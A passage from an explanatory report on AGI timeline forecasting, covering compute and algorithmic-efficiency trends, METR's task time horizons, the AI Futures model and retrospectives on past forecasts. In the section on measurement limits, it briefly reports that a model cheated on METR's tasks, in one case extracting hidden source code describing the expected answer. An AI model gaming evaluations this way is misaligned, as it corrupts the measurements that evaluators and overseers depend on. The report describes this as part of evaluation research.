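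Byrnes checks this against nanochat, a small language-model project by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. Its model matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks and costs about $73 to train, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2 in 2019. The cost fell by a factor of about 600 in seven years, halving roughly every nine months. This is consistent with the standard estimate, but he shows that a much slower rate of invention could also produce it.

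| Source of the saving | Factor | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6x | Epoch AI's trend of 30% a year |
| Better learning algorithms | 5x | Byrnes's guess |
| Software tuned to the hardware | 2.5x | Byrnes's guess |
| Better data | 8x | Byrnes's guess |

Only the hardware factor comes from data. The other three have to multiply to 100, and many other combinations would do that. For example, if better data had contributed 2x, better algorithms could have contributed 20x. His view is therefore consistent with nanochat, but the check doesn't confirm the split. We can be more confident that cheaper hardware should be excluded from the total. Without it, the factor is 100 over seven years, and the halving time is a little over twelve months.

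Byrnes also suspects that some estimates count the same gain twice. One may be the 2025 guess by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, that efficiency was improving about 4x a year. Suppose that a company buys more chips, and the share of chip capacity it uses drops from 60% to 40% because the connections between chips are too slow. Its engineers then rewrite the software and get back to 60%. If a forecaster counts the rewrite as a 1.5x gain in efficiency and also counts the new chips at full value, the product C × A is too high. Byrnes admits that he is guessing at what Amodei meant, and that Amodei knows far more about training.

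Reasoning training can reasonably be counted as an efficiency gain, because it can let a small model match a much larger one that lacks it, which reduces the compute needed for a given level of performance. Epoch AI puts this gain at roughly 10x for early reasoning models. Byrnes leaves such training out because he wants to explain the eight-month halving time, which Ho and colleagues measured on text prediction before reasoning models existed. That makes sense for his purpose, but a forecaster who wants a date for AGI cares about what models can do, and a breakdown without reasoning training omits one of the largest recent gains. The experiments also don't measure how that gain depends on scale. Forethought thinks it probably grows with compute, because a model has to succeed at a task some of the time before training can reinforce its successes, but finds no conclusive evidence.

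### Efficiency as whatever compute doesn't explain

Economists measure technological progress as the growth in output that increases in labour and capital don't explain, which they call the Solow residual. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) points out that the usual estimates of algorithmic progress are residuals of the same kind.

In the product C × A, efficiency and compute are interchangeable, so a 1% gain in either should raise capability equally. Researchers can therefore estimate the effect of compute from scaling laws and use the same number for efficiency. But if new methods help more at larger scale, the two effects can differ, and scaling laws give only the effect of compute.

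We can see why by letting A depend on C:

A = a × C^s, so E = a × C^(1+s)

Here a rises only when somebody improves the methods, and s measures how much the methods' advantage grows with scale. The standard calculation assumes s is 0. For Transformers compared with LSTMs, s is about 0.39, so if training compute grows 4x a year, effective compute grows almost 7x a year even when a stays the same.

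Cunningham and colleagues use the standard assumption to estimate when AI would speed up its own development enough for progress to accelerate without more chips or people. They measure capability on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. For that acceleration to happen, each extra point on the index would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimate an increase of at most about 9% from the gains that Anthropic's engineers report. The 15% threshold assumes efficiency grows 3x a year. Cunningham and colleagues also give rates based on the work of Gundlach and colleagues, 1.5x a year at small scale and 2.5x at the frontier. If 1.5x is closer to what researchers could achieve with a fixed amount of compute, the threshold rises to about 42% under the same formula.

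### What this means for dating AGI

The smooth efficiency curve is poor evidence of a steady supply of ideas. Two changes produced most of the gain that Gundlach and colleagues could explain, and one of them corrected an error. If important inventions arrive at random at a steady average rate, two in eleven years is compatible with a rate between one every 45 years and one every 18 months. This favours Benson-Tilsen's objection that the supply of original ideas hasn't grown along with compute. Byrnes, who expects AGI to come from a different kind of AI, also concludes that researchers usually get close to the limits of an approach quickly and then find only modest improvements.

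But the same experiments support Shulman's argument against Yudkowsky that compute helps researchers find new methods, because an improvement that grows with scale is easier to notice in a large experiment. Forethought imagines a world in which nobody had invented the Transformer by 2026. Even a badly built Transformer would then beat an LSTM by a factor of perhaps 100, so somebody would probably find it soon. The LSTM results also fit well with Mark Xu's suggestion that new methods keep improving at scales where old ones fall behind.

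It is less clear how far this requires the very largest training runs. Josephson reports Tom Davidson's objection that researchers can extrapolate from smaller experiments. Josephson answers that a "small" experiment at a leading company now uses dozens or hundreds of advanced chips, far more compute than most researchers had a few years ago.

Forecasts that multiply compute by efficiency can therefore stay accurate as long as compute keeps growing, even if they are wrong about what causes the efficiency gains. They go wrong when growth in compute slows. In the earlier example with nine orders of magnitude to go, suppose efficiency now improves 2.5x a year. That rate might continue whatever happens to compute, or it might fall to 1.5x a year if compute stayed constant, because the rest of the improvement depends on scale.

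| Growth in training compute | Wait if efficiency doesn't depend on compute | Wait if part of it does |
|---|---|---|
| 4x a year | 9 years | 9 years |
| 2x a year | about 13 years | about 15 years |
| None | about 23 years | about 51 years |

The two cases look identical while compute grows 4x a year, so we couldn't tell from a good record during those years which one we are in. For the same reason, Forethought thinks a legal limit on the size of training runs would delay AI for longer than the usual estimate of 3x a year suggests. It is less sure what researchers would find with much more compute than they have now. If each new scale makes different inventions worthwhile, past rates are a poor guide to future ones, which could be higher or lower.

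A forecaster also has to measure efficiency gains against the same methods as the compute requirement. Cotra's R is the compute needed with the methods of 2020, when developers already had Transformers. The Transformer's growing advantage over LSTMs therefore doesn't reduce R, but it is part of the 2.7x a year that Ho and colleagues estimated. If training compute grows 4x a year, the nine orders of magnitude take about twelve and a half years with Byrnes's 30% annual efficiency improvement, compared with just under nine years at 2.7x, before any allowance for better data or reasoning training.

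## Forecasts that extrapolate measured capability instead of compute

Many forecasters now try to avoid guessing how much compute AGI needs. Instead, they measure how long a task models can complete and extend the trend to estimate when it will reach a chosen threshold. Most of the measurements come from METR, a research organisation that tests how well AI systems work on their own. The measured trend is a better starting point than compute estimates based on the brain or the genome, but forecasters still have to decide what task length to use as the threshold.

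### How METR measures a time horizon

METR gives people and AI agents the same tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. An agent is a language model with tools and a program that lets it act over many steps. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that each task is self-contained and has a result that a computer can check. METR pays skilled contractors, with about five years of experience on average, to do most of the tasks as fast as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times they take when they succeed. Each agent attempts every task six times, and reviewers check the runs for cheating.

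METR next fits a logistic curve to the successes and failures. It can be written as

P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

Here P is the probability that the agent completes a task that takes people time t, and k describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, P is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. METR's 80% horizon is the task length at which the same curve passes through 80%. If k is 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of h, and the 99% horizon is about a hundredth of h. An agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours would then be 99% reliable only on tasks of up to about ten minutes. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more very short tasks.

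A time horizon measures task difficulty by how long people take, and agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster. The 50% success rate at an agent's horizon is an average across tasks. On tasks close to GPT-5's horizon, the agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The contractors also start without background knowledge of the project, so a two-hour task is one that would take a new hire two hours. Somebody who knows the code might need much less.

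### The trend and its competing doubling times

| Model | Release | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | about 3.5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | about 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | tested in spring 2026 | at least 16 hours |

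The first four values come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which added longer tasks. A correction in March 2026 lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. The choice of tasks affects the values more than this correction did. With its original tasks, METR had estimated GPT-5's time horizon at 2 hours and 17 minutes.

Forecasters disagree about how fast the horizon doubles. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, found a doubling time of about seven months since 2019 and suspected it had shortened in 2024. With the newer tasks, METR got 196 days for the whole series but only 89 days for models since 2024. Many forecasters use about four months. The horizon grows roughly 3.3-fold a year if it doubles every seven months, 8-fold if every four months, and 17-fold if every 89 days. Going from 16 hours to a working year of 2,000 hours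 takes seven doublings, which is about four years at the slowest of these rates and under two at the fastest.

The fast rate may be temporary. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a forum post from early 2026, attributes it to reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on tasks and training reinforces whatever succeeded. Developers could quickly increase the compute they used for this while it was a small part of their total. The post predicts a slower trend from 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of compute.

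Doublings of the horizon may not represent equal progress either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Models crossed most of the easy stretch below 30 minutes between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the trend probably exaggerates progress in those two years. But this can't explain the growth since then, because the horizon's roughly twelvefold rise in the year between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.6 was all above that stretch.

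### Why the measurements stop at sixteen hours

To find the length at which a model fails half the time, METR needs tasks on which the model often fails. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report*, most of the original tasks took contractors eight hours or less. The set used for Claude Opus 4.6 had only 19 software tasks longer than eight hours, and the model solved 14 of them at least some of the time, according to a METR employee's post, *I underestimated AI capabilities again*. When a model succeeds on most of the longest tasks, the 50% point lies beyond the data, and the estimate depends on a handful of tasks and on the assumed shape of the curve relating success rate to task length. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

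Cheating also makes a model's time horizon harder to measure. In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected cheating more often than in any public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Its measured horizon depended heavily on how METR treated runs that involved cheating. For Claude Opus 5.5 in September, METR (2026) based its capability testing on five difficult tasks, which included competing to train a small language model quickly and assessing a set of conceptual arguments.

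METR released a larger update on 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It adds tasks far longer than the earlier ones and some that are more open-ended, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of a report by *MIT Technology Review*. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially. The sixteen-hour limit therefore came from one set of tasks, and models kept improving after they reached it.

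### The AI Futures model

The best-known forecast based on time horizons comes from the AI Futures Project, a small group led by Daniel Kokotajlo that published its model in December 2025. The model's first milestone is the Automated Coder, a much narrower achievement than AGI. It is an AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

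If the doubling time d is constant, the wait until the horizon reaches a required length H is

t = d × log₂(H/H₀)

where H₀ is today's horizon. This has the same form as the compute calculation, with H in place of R. The AI Futures model also contains a compute requirement. As Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) explain in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, they use the required horizon to work out how much effective compute an Automated Coder would take, and then project when developers will have that much. So R is still there, but it now comes from a trend in what models can do and applies to software engineering alone.

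Forecasters still have to choose H, the horizon they require. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Kokotajlo reduced the 80% horizon he requires for an Automated Coder from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. A threefold reduction is log₂(3), or about 1.6 doublings. At a doubling time of four months, that alone brings the date forward by about six months. His median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, so the shorter required horizon could account for roughly a third of the change. The other reasons were data from new models, METR's revised tasks, and a shorter doubling time, which Kokotajlo reduced from five and a half months to four. Lifland reduced his to four and a half.

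The table shows how much the endpoint matters. The starting point is an 80% horizon of four hours, the figure for Claude Mythos Preview in Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, and a year means 2,000 working hours.

| Required 80% horizon | Doublings to go | Wait at 4 months each | Wait at 7 months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 working month | 5.4 | 1.8 years | 3.1 years |
| 1 working year | 9.0 | 3.0 years | 5.2 years |
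| 3 working years | 10.6 | 3.5 years | 6.2 years |
| 30 working years | 13.9 | 4.6 years | 8.1 years |

As in the compute calculation, the forecast date depends on the logarithm of the endpoint, so a bad choice of endpoint changes the date relatively little. Requiring a horizon of thirty years instead of one adds only about 20 months at the faster rate. The logarithm doesn't help if no finite horizon is enough, and in August Lifland and colleagues conceded that it is unclear whether any finite horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder. This problem closely resembles the critics' stronger claim about R, that no amount of compute is enough for current methods.

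They also note strong disagreement about whether the doublings will get shorter as effective compute grows. Suppose the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. Nine doublings then take about two years instead of three, and the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months. On this curve, the date depends heavily on the assumed 10% and very little on the choice of H. A few years of data aren't enough to estimate that percentage precisely.

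Because of these weaknesses, the August update adds two other ways to set the requirement, revenue and coding uplift. The forecasters prefer uplift, which is the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. They extrapolate the amount by which uplift exceeds 1. If uplift were 1.5 today and an Automated Coder required 9 (both invented figures), that amount would have to grow from 0.5 to 8, which is four doublings. Uplift is closer than task length to what the forecasters care about, but they still have to decide how much uplift an Automated Coder would provide.

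In the AI Futures model, as in Davidson's, AI speeds up research, which brings later milestones closer. One of these is the Superhuman AI Researcher, roughly the point at which a company would rather have only automated researchers than the best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo gave this a 50% chance of happening before 2029. By 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all considered it likely in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026).

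The change came mainly from METR's estimate that AI was already speeding up research at Anthropic. That single estimate moved the forecast by more than a year, about twice as far as Kokotajlo's threefold change of endpoint. However, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) discloses that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, also moved towards earlier dates but kept the probability for 2027 below 50%.

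### What happens to the trend if compute slows

Time horizons and compute have both grown exponentially since 2019, so an extrapolation of one may depend on the other. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, work out the connection from two assumptions. The first is that the horizon depends only on effective compute. This gives

growth of horizon = m × (growth of C + growth of A)

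with growth rates in natural logarithms. The factor m is the percentage by which the horizon grows when training compute grows 1% and methods stay the same. They estimate it at about 0.45, which means that ten times the compute makes the horizon about 2.8 times longer.

The second assumption is that algorithmic progress depends on the compute available for experiments, and that ideas become harder to find over time. Under this assumption, a steady rise in experimental compute produces a steady rise in A. If training and experimental compute grow together, the growth of the horizon is proportional to the growth of compute, so halving compute growth also halves horizon growth.

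Applying this to OpenAI's own projection of its spending, in which compute growth slows from about 2028, puts a 50% horizon of one month in 2033 instead of 2029, and an 80% horizon of one month seven years later than the simple trend implies. More demanding milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress needed to reach them happens after compute growth slows. These delays are measured against the old trend, in which horizons double every seven months, so they don't apply directly to forecasts that use a doubling time of four months.

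The equation can also be solved for A, the rate of algorithmic progress. A seven-month doubling time is a growth rate of 1.19 a year. Dividing that by 0.454 and subtracting 1.39, the growth rate of training compute that increases 4x a year, gives 1.23, or algorithmic progress of about 3.4x a year. Whitfill and colleagues get 3.5x from their data, with a 95% interval from about 2x to 37x. Their central estimate is close to what Ho and colleagues found for text prediction, even though it includes post-training and uses a more practical measure of ability. But with a four-month doubling time and everything else unchanged, the result is about 24x a year. Either algorithmic progress has become much faster since 2024, or the same increase in compute now lengthens the horizon by more than it used to, perhaps because developers use compute for reinforcement learning.

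The estimate of m is the weakest part. It comes from two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, and the researchers inferred most of the models' horizons from other benchmarks. A straight line on logarithmic scales fits the data well, but the trend flattens slightly for the largest models. If returns to compute decline accordingly, the delay to a one-week horizon grows from two years to seven.

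The second assumption is more disputable. If only compute limits progress, automated researchers can't accelerate it by adding labour, and Whitfill and colleagues say that their model rules out a feedback loop driven by software alone. Including human researchers barely changes the result, since halving the growth of compute would still reduce the growth of the horizon by about 45%, instead of 50%. But that calculation uses the past growth of OpenAI's staff, about 1.6x a year, and millions of automated researchers would be a very different input. The AI Futures forecasters expect the kind of acceleration that this model excludes, which is a large part of why the two approaches give such different dates.

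### Whether tasks with clear scores are enough

METR's tasks have clear goals and answers that a computer can check, while most jobs involve other people, incomplete instructions and results that are hard to judge. METR acknowledges this and reports that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result than when automatic tests scored it. Reinforcement learning also works best where success is easy to check. Developers can therefore improve the abilities METR measures more easily than the ones it doesn't, and a forecaster who extends METR's curve to all cognitive work is extrapolating from the most favourable cases.

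Other kinds of work could still follow the same trend with a delay. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) compared software with other areas, including self-driving and using ordinary computer programs. The horizons differed greatly in length, but most grew exponentially. If a horizon is 100 times shorter than software's and doubles every four months, it will reach software's current level in only a little over two years. If it doubles more slowly than software's, the gap keeps widening.

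Data from inside AI companies suggest that the gap may be widening. Naam uses figures published by OpenAI and Google to estimate that their models succeed 80% of the time on real internal tasks of up to about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores are 33 and 41 times as long. Part of the difference arises because METR measures task length by the time its contractors take, which may be up to ten times as long as an expert who knows the project would need. Even a tenfold difference would leave a factor of three or four unexplained. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied, which is a bigger problem for the extrapolation. Researchers may give harder or vaguer tasks to better models, which would hide some of the progress, and Naam's figure for OpenAI includes his own adjustment for ambiguous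 tasks. Still, these data are the most direct evidence available about the work that the AI Futures forecasters expect AI to take over.

Forecasters have a good reply to the objection that coding isn't general intelligence. If AI can automate AI research, they don't need to extrapolate every ability, because faster research would supply the missing ones. METR's tasks are mostly software and machine learning, so they are reasonably close to that work. Sarma and colleagues also treat this kind of ability as a warning sign, and suggest that governments should revise long timelines once AI can complete several-week software projects on its own.

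But research also takes judgement about which problems are worth pursuing, and the November tasks were partly designed to test it. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. An AI could pass the Automated Coder threshold with these weaknesses, since human researchers would still choose the experiments. It would then reduce the labour each experiment takes and probably help people find new ideas sooner. How much sooner depends on whether labour or compute is the tighter limit, and on whether more experiments would uncover the missing ideas. The time-horizon curve doesn't settle either question, so it is better evidence for the date of an Automated Coder than for the date of AGI.

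## How past compute-based forecasts turned out

Forecasters have been predicting AGI from the growth of computing power since the 1980s, and some of their predictions are now old enough to check. They have mostly been right about how fast hardware would improve, but have done worse at estimating how much compute AGI needs and how quickly better methods reduce that amount.

### Moravec, Kurzweil and Legg

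In 1988, Hans Moravec estimated that the human brain performs about 10¹³ operations per second. He expected supercomputers to reach that speed by about 2010 and strong AI, roughly the same thing as AGI, to arrive around the same time. Supercomputers were that fast by then, but AGI had not arrived, and he later moved his prediction to 2040.

Moravec's estimate covers running a mind, not training one. A machine running at the speed he estimated for a billion seconds, the lifetime Cotra uses in Bio Anchors, would perform 10²² operations. GPT-3 took about ten times as many to train and was nowhere near AGI. Moravec could still be right about the brain, since somebody may eventually find methods as efficient as the brain's, but he couldn't have predicted when from the price of computers.

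Around 2000, the inventor Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, used similar reasoning to predict AGI in the late 2020s. It's too early to know whether they were right, although many forecasters now give dates close to theirs. Very similar reasoning had also produced forecasts of 2010 and 2040, and with dates spread over thirty years, one of them was fairly likely to land near whatever date people later favoured.

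### What Bio Anchors got wrong

We can check Bio Anchors in more detail because Cotra forecast each input separately. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Scott Alexander compares her forecasts, and Davidson's, with Epoch AI's data for 2020–2025. Both forecasters came close on spending and on the price of compute, even though they wrote before most of the current data-centre boom. They left out the length of training runs, which also affects how much compute is used to train a model. Their big mistake was to underestimate algorithmic progress. They expected efficiency to improve about 30% a year, but Epoch AI estimates that it improved 200% a year.

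| Yearly growth | Expected | Epoch AI's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | about 2.8x (implied by the other two rows) | 3.6x |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1.3x | 3.0x |
| Effective compute | 3.6x | 10.7x |

Over six years, growth of 3.6x a year multiplies effective compute by about 2,200, and growth of 10.7x multiplies it by 1.5 million. On a logarithmic scale, algorithmic progress accounts for about three-quarters of the difference.

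Cotra relied mainly on the study by Hernandez and Brown, which had only six data points. Each was the FLOP needed to retrain an image classifier published between 2012 and 2019 until it matched AlexNet's accuracy. Cotra also had two rough comparisons. The time commercial software needed to solve a standard set of optimisation problems had halved every 13 months for two decades, and an older study of six areas of computing suggested halving times of 13 to 36 months.

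She then chose a slower rate than Hernandez and Brown had found, partly because a transformative model might need separate advances in vision, language and motor control. Their 16-month halving time is equivalent to 1.7x a year, so even using it unchanged would have left her far below 3x. Her adjustment accounts for a little under a third of the error, and the rest comes from assuming that language models would improve at the pace of image classifiers.

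Alexander attributes the difference to task difficulty, since matching AlexNet had become easy. Later research found that algorithmic progress can be ten times faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, where researchers have already made most of the gains. If he is right, Cotra adjusted in the wrong direction, because AGI is presumably harder than any task in the data.

However, 3x a year may be too high for her compute requirement, because it includes gains from the switch to Transformers, which developers had already made by 2020. Byrnes guesses that the remaining improvements to learning algorithms are about 30% a year, the same as her forecast. In his view, she was roughly right about learning algorithms but missed the gains from better data and reasoning training. If current methods can produce AGI, those gains still bring it closer, so her forecast was too slow even if Byrnes is right.

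Cotra had warned readers that she had "done very little research into algorithmic progress trends." The blogger Nostalgebraist mainly objected that the model depended on Moore's law continuing, and mentioned the thin evidence on algorithms only briefly. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, guessed two years later that algorithms would improve faster than she had assumed. He also objected that she had used single values instead of ranges for inputs like the rate of algorithmic progress, which probably made her forecast too confident. According to Alexander, her forecast gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the current median.

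### Has anyone tested the anchors?

Cotra's distribution for R is much harder to check than her trends. If effective compute has grown 10.7x a year from GPT-3's 10²³ FLOP in 2020, the largest training run of 2026 uses about 10²⁹ effective FLOP, measured in 2020 methods. This is above the lifetime anchor's median of 10²⁸ but two orders of magnitude below the short-horizon anchor. The absence of transformative AI therefore counts mainly against the lifetime anchor, which she gave a weight of only 5%.

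If the trend continued at the same rate, effective compute would pass the other medians in these years:

| Anchor | Median R | Year passed at 10.7x a year |
|---|---|---|
| Network, short horizon | 10³¹ FLOP | 2028 |
| Network, medium horizon | 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP | 2031 |
| Network, long horizon | 10³⁸ FLOP | 2035 |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ FLOP | 2037 or 2038 |

On this trend, the next dozen years would test Bio Anchors far more severely than the last six have. If developers passed all four medians without producing transformative AI, the 10% probability that Cotra assigned to requirements above all the anchors would start to look much too small.

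Alexander thinks we can already rule out the shortest horizon, because METR has found that models can do most tasks that take people seconds and transformative AI hasn't followed. But METR's horizon is the length of a task, while Cotra's is the amount of experience a model needs for each data point in training. Language models can now complete some tasks that take people hours, even though developers train them largely on predicting the next token, which gives feedback almost immediately. If anything, this suggests that long tasks need less long-horizon training than Cotra feared.

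He also finds that the choice of anchors hardly affects the forecast date. Keeping only the brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the model's output, because the high and low anchors roughly cancel out. He can't tell whether Cotra's weighted average worked as intended or she was lucky.

### The 2025 rerun of Davidson's model

Alexander supports his diagnosis with a calculation by John Crox, who reran Davidson's model in 2025 and got a date of about 2030. Alexander attributes that date to Epoch AI's newer data, but Crox changed two inputs, and only one of them was a measured trend.

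Crox's first change was to raise the annual growth of effective compute from about 2.5x to about 12x. The new rate is close to Alexander's 10.7x, since Crox multiplies the same 3x for algorithms by a slightly higher figure for training compute. The two differ more on the old rate. Crox's 2.5x comes from the original settings of Davidson's interactive model, whereas Alexander says Cotra and Davidson expected 3.6x. Alexander also gives 3.6x as the actual growth of training compute alone, so one of his two 3.6x figures may be a mistake. On a logarithmic scale, effective compute grew almost twice as fast as expected according to Alexander's figures, and 2.7 times as fast according to Crox's.

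Crox's second change was to cut R from 10³⁶ FLOP to about 2 × 10³². He started from late-2024 models such as OpenAI's o1, whose effective compute he estimated at about 10²⁷ FLOP. He guessed that they could automate 2.5% of AI research tasks, and used Davidson's estimate that going from 1% to 100% takes six orders of magnitude more effective compute. To check the lower figure of 1%, he noted that it implies researchers earning $500,000 a year would pay around $500 a month for AI tools, which he thought reasonable.

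The table shows the model's predicted dates for full economic automation, the point at which AI could do every task that people did in 2020. This target is broader than AGI because it includes physical work.

| Inputs | Full economic automation |
|---|---|
| Original settings | 2040 |
| Faster growth only | late 2034 |
| Lower requirement only | 2032 |
| Both changes | late 2028 |

The starting date of 2040 differs from the 2043 in Davidson's report, probably because it comes from one run with best-guess inputs rather than the median of many runs. The date of about 2030 is the mean of three scenarios, in which automation arrives in 2026, 2027–28 and 2035.

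Together, the two changes bring the date forward by about eleven years. More than half of that shift comes from the new guess at the requirement, which accounts for eight years if we apply it first and six if we apply it second. With Epoch AI's trends alone, the model gives late 2034. That is still much closer than 2040 if AGI arrives around 2030, but the result weakens Alexander's claim that correcting the growth rates was enough.

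Crox's way of choosing R has one advantage over the biological anchors, because he starts from systems that exist. He still has to estimate the gap between those systems and full automation. If he assumes that the models of 2024 could automate 1% of research tasks, R rises only to about 5 × 10³² FLOP. If he also widens the gap from six orders of magnitude to eight, R rises to about 10³⁵ FLOP. R therefore depends mostly on the size of the gap, for which Davidson had only indirect evidence.

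### The score for *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo, Lifland and their colleagues published in April 2025, describes AI progress in detail from then until a rapid takeoff to superintelligence in 2027. Lifland said in a podcast interview, AXRP's *50* (2026), that the scenario's timeline was similar to Kokotajlo's median when they started writing. Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project later wrote that his own median for a superhuman coder was 2030, although their model gave December 2028.

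In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project graded its own predictions for 2025 and found that the quantities it could measure had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace.

| Quantity | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software engineering | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
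| First AI company valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| 80% time horizon for coding | Growth in line with a 2027 takeoff | 1.04 times the predicted pace |

The last figure depends on which prediction we use. The forecasters' first published graph contained an error, and measured against it the pace was only 0.66. The overall score also depends on the averaging method. The forecasters preferred to average over categories, because seven of the fifteen predictions were about compute. A simple average of all fifteen gives 75%, and the median is 84%.

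Compute grew mostly as predicted, while the benchmark score and the estimated effect of AI on research fell behind. This fits the forecasters' view that most of their uncertainty is about what a given amount of compute can achieve. The largest training run may be an exception to the growth in compute. The forecasters thought it likely, with very wide uncertainty, that no leading company had trained a model with substantially more compute than GPT-4.5, which came out in February 2025. The basic calculation extrapolates the size of the largest training run, so a pause there would matter more than the growth in total compute.

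The worst score, 17%, was for how much AI speeds up AI research. One of the graders explained in a discussion on the blog Second Thoughts that this was mostly because they had revised their estimate of the starting point. They wrote the scenario before METR published an experiment in which experienced programmers worked more slowly with AI tools. Afterwards, the AI Futures Project lowered its estimate of the speedup in early 2025, so the level it had originally expected for that period arrived only late in the year.

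Lifland and colleagues reported that the overall score had risen to 70–90% by August 2026, but they had also dropped some of the old predictions, including the missed benchmark. The AI Futures Project counted the prediction that the Chinese government would consolidate the country's AI projects as a miss. The scenario's prediction that Chinese models would trail the best American ones by six months was about right, as the actual gap was about seven.

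The forecasters turn a score into a date by slowing the rest of the scenario to match. At 65% of the predicted pace, a takeoff predicted to span 2027 would run from late 2027 to mid-2029, or from mid-2028 to mid-2030 after allowing for slower growth in compute and staff. This is sensible if the rest of the scenario is wrong only about speed, but checking the predictions for 2025 can't show whether it is. A model can reach every benchmark score in the early part of the scenario and still lack something it needs for the later part.

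In November, METR estimated that AI progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, mostly because of AI. Lifland and colleagues calculated that this put AI's contribution five months ahead of *AI 2027*. That quantity had the worst score in February and was now the furthest ahead of schedule. Even in the most aggressive of their own August forecasts, a speedup this large had less than a 4% chance. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that Ryan Greenblatt, another prominent forecaster, had expected a speedup of only 1.15x to 1.3x this year.

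Either the August model was badly wrong about the following three months, or METR's estimate is too high. METR's own range of 1.3x to 3x is consistent with either explanation. Four METR researchers spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), but the company's redactions keep outsiders from settling the question. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to tell exactly how much. Even so, Lifland moved his median forecast for the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher from about 2030 to 2027.

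### Forecasts of benchmark scores

People who forecast benchmark results directly have both overestimated and underestimated progress. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and experienced forecasters, said in 2026 that recent results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that another group expected more progress in 2025 than occurred. These findings concern different groups, so they don't contradict each other, but neither shows that forecasters in general expect too little or too much progress.

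Forecasters who predict benchmark scores more accurately won't necessarily predict the date of AGI more accurately. In Epoch AI's data, people who expected human-level AI before 2030 also tended to expect higher scores, for example on the mathematics test FrontierMath. But somebody who thinks benchmarks are a poor measure of progress towards AGI can expect high scores and still expect AGI to arrive late. Epoch AI describes this view of benchmarks as a crucial difference between Lifland and Mechanize, a company whose founders expect AGI later, so they could agree on every score for the next two years and still disagree about the date.

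### What an old forecast can prove

Until AGI arrives, the only forecasts we can prove wrong are those whose dates have passed. Moravec's forecast of 2010 was wrong, and little time remains for Crox's most aggressive scenario, which has full automation by the end of 2026. Cotra's median of 2052 could still be right. Alexander says it no longer seems plausible, but he is comparing it with other forecasts, which now mostly fall between the late 2020s and the 2040s.

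*Situational awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) also can't yet score the most important claims in a well-known 2024 essay by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. It grades his prediction of AGI by 2027 as "open" and his prediction of an intelligence explosion in 2027–29 as "pending".

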